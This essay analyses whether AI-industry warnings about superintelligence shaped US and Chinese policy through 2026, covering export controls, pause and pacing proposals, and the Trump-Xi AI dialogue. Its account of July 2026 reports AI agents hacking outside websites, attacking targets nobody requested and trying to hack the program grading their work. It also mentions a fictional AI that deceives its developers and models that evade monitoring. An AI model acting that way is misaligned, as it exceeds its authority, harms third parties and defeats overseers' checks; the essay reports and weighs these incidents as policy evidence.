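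The commenter akash agreed that the essay had probably been influential, but asked whether the movement had made Aschenbrenner write his China chapter as he did. Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, another forum for AI safety, answered that a good part of Aschenbrenner's influence and intellectual growth came from the movement. He doubted Aschenbrenner would have written the essay without it, or without mentors such as Holden Karnofsky, a prominent funder of AI safety work.

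Aschenbrenner's career supports Habryka's claim. He co-founded the effective altruism group at Columbia, according to Goldman. He then worked for a charitable fund alongside William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, before joining OpenAI's Superalignment team. He later hired Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper that models how races make AI developers careless.

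But helping to form someone's ideas doesn't make a whole movement responsible for what he does with them. One commenter in the discussion compared the movement to the physicists of the 1930s, without whom there would have been no atomic bomb, though most of them weren't trying to build one. The commenter assumed that Aschenbrenner's mentors hadn't hoped for an arms race either.

A harsher critic thought the result was predictable, because the safety movement had spent years telling people that superintelligence was near and immensely powerful. The critic said the movement could hardly act surprised when some of those people wanted to build it first. Someone asked in reply whether safety advocates should have lied, and added that many had in fact kept quiet about how powerful AI might become. They thought this probably hadn't helped, because people would notice anyway once AI started to become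 that powerful.

That answer defends warning people about AI, but not everything in Aschenbrenner's essay. Safety advocates had warned that superintelligence might be powerful and near. Aschenbrenner added that China was the rival to beat and that a treaty before victory was fanciful, and many of them rejected both claims. Some people in AI safety felt he had sold out, a former OpenAI researcher told Goldman, though others agreed with most of his predictions and were glad he had publicised them.

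Export controls are a more awkward case for the movement. One commenter considered them a declaration of hostility and enough on their own to start an arms race. Another, who had opposed work on the controls from the start, complained that effective altruists celebrated them as one of their great policy successes. If the movement helped bring about the controls, it may have provoked China more that way than through Aschenbrenner, because they gave China a concrete reason to build up its own chip industry.

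### What Washington did not do

In August 2024, Kannegieter warned in *AI Timelines and National Security* that leaders who believed the country's survival depended on winning within a few years "could potentially rationalize almost anything". He mentioned nationalising the laboratories and restricting foreign researchers. A government that fully accepted Aschenbrenner's argument would probably have taken most of the steps in the table below. The right-hand column draws on Dubach's scorecard, which covers events up to May 2026.

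| A government racing for superintelligence might | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| Merge the leading laboratories | Left them in competition, while buying AI from them for defence |
| Pay for a crash programme | Congress didn't appropriate the trillions Aschenbrenner expected, and private companies led the $500 billion Stargate data-centre plan |
| Use emergency powers to secure supplies | Didn't invoke the Defense Production Act for such a project |
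| Build AI with a coalition of democracies | Made separate deals, including one for 70,000 advanced chips for Emirati and Saudi companies |

Governments can also race by removing obstacles for companies. The administration ordered faster permits for data centres on the day it published the Action Plan. This suited the companies and made a public programme less necessary. This approach may be less safe than the single project Aschenbrenner proposed, because it left nobody able to order all the laboratories to pause.

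In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take down its Fable and Mythos models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Officials had heard concerns about the models' safety and about what Mythos might do to the financial system. The government thus exercised some of the authority over laboratories that Aschenbrenner had predicted, but used it to hold back a leading American AI company.

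Chip sales are the best test of the essays' influence, because both authors wanted to keep advanced chips from China. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in May it scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of limits on chip exports worldwide. It reversed the H20 decision in July, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. A deal to sell the more powerful H200 followed in December. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

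Policy tightened again in November 2026, with new rules meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). Anthropic had asked for such a measure in May, so its influence is plausible. But the Commission had warned about the same loophole in 2024, and Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that the rules came amid divisions within the administration.

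The next day Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter. Washington had approved the sales, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026), so the halt doesn't show that the government had become stricter about them. Later that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (ABC News, 2026).

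Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until that month, had long argued that giving up the Chinese market would hurt American industry. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him calling it "a disservice to our country". His argument makes sense if the race is for the largest AI ecosystem, since every chip sold to China takes business from Huawei, but if the race is for superintelligence, each sale helps China. For most of 2025 and 2026, Washington acted as though the race was for the largest ecosystem.

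## Did insider urgency also make restraint easier to argue for?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei warned readers about China, but they also said that AI more capable than people might be only a few years away. A government that doesn't believe this has no reason to limit such AI, let alone negotiate over it. Warnings from inside the industry may therefore have helped the case for restraint, even when the people giving them also argued for a race.

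### A deadline without a rival

Someone can think superintelligence is near without thinking that America must build it before China does. The two beliefs can push a government in opposite directions. In the payoff example, the greater the risk of losing control, the more a state can distrust its rival and still do better by holding back. If *p* is that risk and *r* is the chance that the rival races, the state should hold back when

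*r* < 1.1 − 0.1 ÷ *p*

| Risk of losing control | Hold back if the rival's chance of racing is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 15% | 43% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 30% | 77% |
| 50% | 90% |

Suppose a government puts the risk at 15% and the chance that its rival will race at 50%. By these numbers, it should race. If an insider persuades the government that superintelligence will arrive before anyone can control it, and the government raises its estimate of the risk to 30%, it should hold back. But if the insider also persuades the government that the rival is 80% likely to race, it should race after all, even though it now thinks the risk is twice as high as before.

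The best evidence that urgency can help the case for restraint comes from May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement named no rival. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met all three men the week before. He said publicly that his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and a week later he announced the summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration, which set no limits.

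In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, went further with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement conveys urgency by noting that leading companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, but it doesn't mention China. Its signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. By December 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing had adopted the ban.

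"AI 2027", a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, combines a short timeline with a race against China. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. In the scenario, an American company discovers that its best AI may be deceiving it while a Chinese competitor is close behind. The story has two endings. In one, the Americans race on and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down and regain control, though a handful of people end up with enormous power. "AI 2027" does not present the second ending as a recommendation.

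Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read this warning, a story in which racing China leads to extinction. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. One interview can't show what he would have said without reading the story, but it does show that a frightening deadline can leave a politician's view of China unchanged.

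### Who would race "safely"?

Tegmark used the October 2025 statement to sort safety advocates into two camps. People in the first would race to superintelligence "safely". They typically argue that someone will build it anyway because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should get there first. People in the second reject the race because they expect it to end in tyranny, machines that nobody can control, or extinction. Members of both camps had signed the 2023 statement. Tegmark says he offered the 2025 one to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed.

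He also thinks the camps want different laws. Those who would race tend to favour voluntary commitments, while the other camp wants binding standards like those that keep a medicine off the market until independent experts approve it. He admits that someone who works for an AI company could belong to either camp. One person at a top company told him they would have signed if not for the effect on their career.

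A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that most of the movement's money and influence was on the racing side, which was why the writer had largely stopped identifying as an effective altruist. But in an informal poll, 60% of respondents wanted AGI never built, paused now, or paused once it crossed some threshold, while 5% wanted to speed it up in a safe American laboratory. The poll drew only 39 votes, probably none from large donors.

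Someone who refuses to sign doesn't necessarily want to race. They might oppose racing but think a ban unenforceable, or object to signing one whose terms nobody had defined. Tegmark answers the second objection by saying that lawyers can settle definitions once politicians want a ban. His division is most useful for showing that people who fear AI can favor different policies. Aschenbrenner, for example, fears an intelligence explosion but wants the United States to reach it first. Amodei's position had become harder to classify by 2026.

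### "When AI Builds Itself"

In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set out Anthropic's case for being able to slow down. They warned that AI might soon design and train its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Most of their evidence came from inside the company. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. In a standard test, Anthropic asks each new model to make a small AI training program run faster. The best model made it about three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

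Engineers were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Favaro and Clark said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. People also still chose which problems to work on. Favaro and Clark thought AI might never learn to do that well, but this did not reassure them much, because most research consists of small experiments that AI can already run.

Anthropic's policy proposal was more conditional than many headlines suggested. The company wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI development. Several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. An agreement would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it, and who decides. If such a system existed, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause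 along with the others, but it made no firm promise to do so.

Favaro and Clark explained why it would be hard to check compliance with an agreement. Developers can hide a training run far more easily than a missile silo, they use chips and electricity that have many other purposes, and whoever cheats could take the lead. They cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors verified the destruction of missiles, as proof that rivals can manage something similar. But they noted that such systems took decades to build and that "we don't have that long". An earlier arrival of superintelligence would make an agreement more necessary while leaving less time to make it work.

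"When AI builds itself" argues that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly put a different company in front. Amodei objects to democracies stopping alone for a similar reason, but the paper doesn't mention China and treats foreign laboratories as necessary partners in an agreement. A few weeks earlier, in "2028", Anthropic had asked Washington to lock in its lead over China. A government could pursue both policies by holding on to its lead until it had a deal, but Chinese officials who had read "2028" might be less willing to trust the offer of an agreement.

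### Suspicion in China and Washington

The proposal came three days after Anthropic, which investors had just valued at $965 billion, filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made much more of the timing in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), arguing that the same figures could warn the public and impress investors, and that a pause would make it harder for newcomers to catch up. Five days after the proposal, Anthropic released two more models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

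The Fudan researchers were also suspicious of the company's ties to American security agencies. They cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. They noted that the company refused to let Claude carry out mass surveillance of Americans but set no such limit for foreigners. This is a serious objection for a Chinese reader, because a company that helps a rival's spies is a poor choice to propose an inspection system, even if its technical warnings are accurate.

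These doubts reflected a wider distrust. According to *MAD problem*, an article on the prospects for AI arms control, some people in China feared that requests to share safety data were a ruse to obtain the country's secrets. Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear negotiations at the Carnegie Endowment, said that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically stronger country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century have made officials wary of deals that might lock the country into second place.

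Critics in Washington suspected a different motive. According to the Fudan researchers, David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science council, argued that Anthropic was using fear to get rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors. Two days before the proposal, the White House had issued an order favouring voluntary partnerships over compulsory approval of new models. The Council on Foreign Relations called the plan "an extremely complex process of AI arms control" and explained why the race couldn't slow down. The technical claims also met doubt in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the report a "bait and switch", because engineers working faster with AI tools is not the same as AI improving itself.

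A financial motive doesn't make the figures wrong, and people who had distrusted Anthropic for years could easily dismiss them. But the reception does show a limit on what insiders can achieve, because the people who know the most about what their systems can do also gain the most from being believed. In both capitals, critics could agree that AI was advancing quickly and still refuse to let Anthropic decide what to do about it.

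### From a pause to "pacing"

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked outside websites during internal work. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, both companies stopped training new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. Both spoke in favour of coordinating the pace of development.

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, days after one of his employees quit over safety, as Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) reported. In January he had considered any substantial slowdown untenable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in one of the July incidents, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had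 asked them to and tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access much like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for anyone else.

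In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's own company was winning. Two months later, Amodei proposed legislation that would include testing, audits and speed limits, which is much closer to what opponents of racing such as Tegmark want than to voluntary promises. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wanted America to seek coordination with China and keep its export controls. Amodei had moved towards restraint, citing new evidence about the machines, but he still framed AI as a race and had not changed his view of China.

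By December, the leading companies were discussing what a common limit should measure. OpenAI's Pachocki had proposed pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Kaplan replied that development must not reach recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he objected to relying on loss alone. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises his three reasons. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, a problem that OpenAI's own models illustrate. It is also easy to manipulate, because a company can shift the number by changing how it trains or tests. Finally, a cap could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

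| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Lower loss is better, so a rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Each company also calculates loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers. Kaplan prefers to combine measures of overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

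This is practical work on restraint, and insiders are probably the only people who could do it. But the data also revealed three unreleased Anthropic models, the latest well ahead of anything the company had released, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) pointed them out to its Chinese readers. Figures published to help everyone slow down could also persuade Beijing that it was further behind than it had thought.

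### What did Trump and Xi agree?

Two days after Amodei's September essay, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that worries about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Trump and Xi met on 24 and 25 September, set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House didn't say what would count as an incident or what each side would have to disclose.

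The official name is the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump had decided that all AI should be called "super intelligence", thinking the word "artificial" inaccurate, and Xi went along with it. The name doesn't mean that the leaders had accepted the warnings about superintelligence.

American officials gave mostly practical reasons for the talks. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) that no government had a department of AI, so it wasn't clear whom to call when something went wrong. He compared the channel to the Cold War link between the White House and the Kremlin. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". That worry was sensible after the July hacking incidents, because Beijing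 might mistake an American AI breaking into a Chinese network on its own for an attack.

None of these officials credited Aschenbrenner, Amodei or any other insider. Al Jazeera reported that Trump and Xi had both rejected recent calls from inside the American technology industry to slow down, so both had evidently heard them. Greer also described advanced chips as "the way we stay ahead in the race for superintelligence" and said the talks didn't cover selling them.

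Trump and Xi agreed no limit on how fast or how far either country could develop AI. Trump said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A week after the summit, The Star ran the headline *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

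Trump did ask more of American companies. On 29 September he announced the voluntary accord described earlier, which calls for internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei saw similarities to his plan for embedded evaluators, so his influence is plausible. But Trump could have wanted audits anyway, to build public trust in AI.

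Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the trip, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In April he had told the Wall Street Journal, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," and his new speech still described competition for supremacy. At the meeting, both leaders agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work, and that Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies at the same time.

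### Did the warnings cause any of this?

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, a few weeks before "Situational Awareness" appeared. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen statement extended an idea that both governments already accepted, so it is little evidence that the warnings of 2025 and 2026 had any effect.

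The September dialogue is a better candidate. It followed "When AI builds itself" by less than four months and Amodei's essay by less than two weeks. But it also followed the hacking incidents, which gave both governments a reason to want a hotline even if they dismissed every prediction about superintelligence. Amodei had thought about the danger for years and still cited one of those incidents as a reason for changing his mind, so the incidents may have influenced officials too.

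Earlier warnings could still have mattered by teaching people how to interpret the failures. An official who had read "AI 2027" might have seen the July incidents as the start of something worse, while one who had never heard of loss of control might have seen them as ordinary security lapses. We can't test this, because every government had heard the warnings by July 2026.

White House papers might help show how much credit insiders deserve for the incident channel, but nobody outside the government has seen them. Insiders would deserve much of the credit if officials drafted the channel before July and cited warnings from the laboratories, and less if the first draft came after the hacking and discussed only that. Even complete records would not answer the harder question for safety advocates of whether insiders who warned about the danger without mentioning China would have obtained more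 than a hotline. Trump's stated reason for refusing guardrails was American leadership, but he had signed an order to maintain that leadership in 2019, long before either essay.
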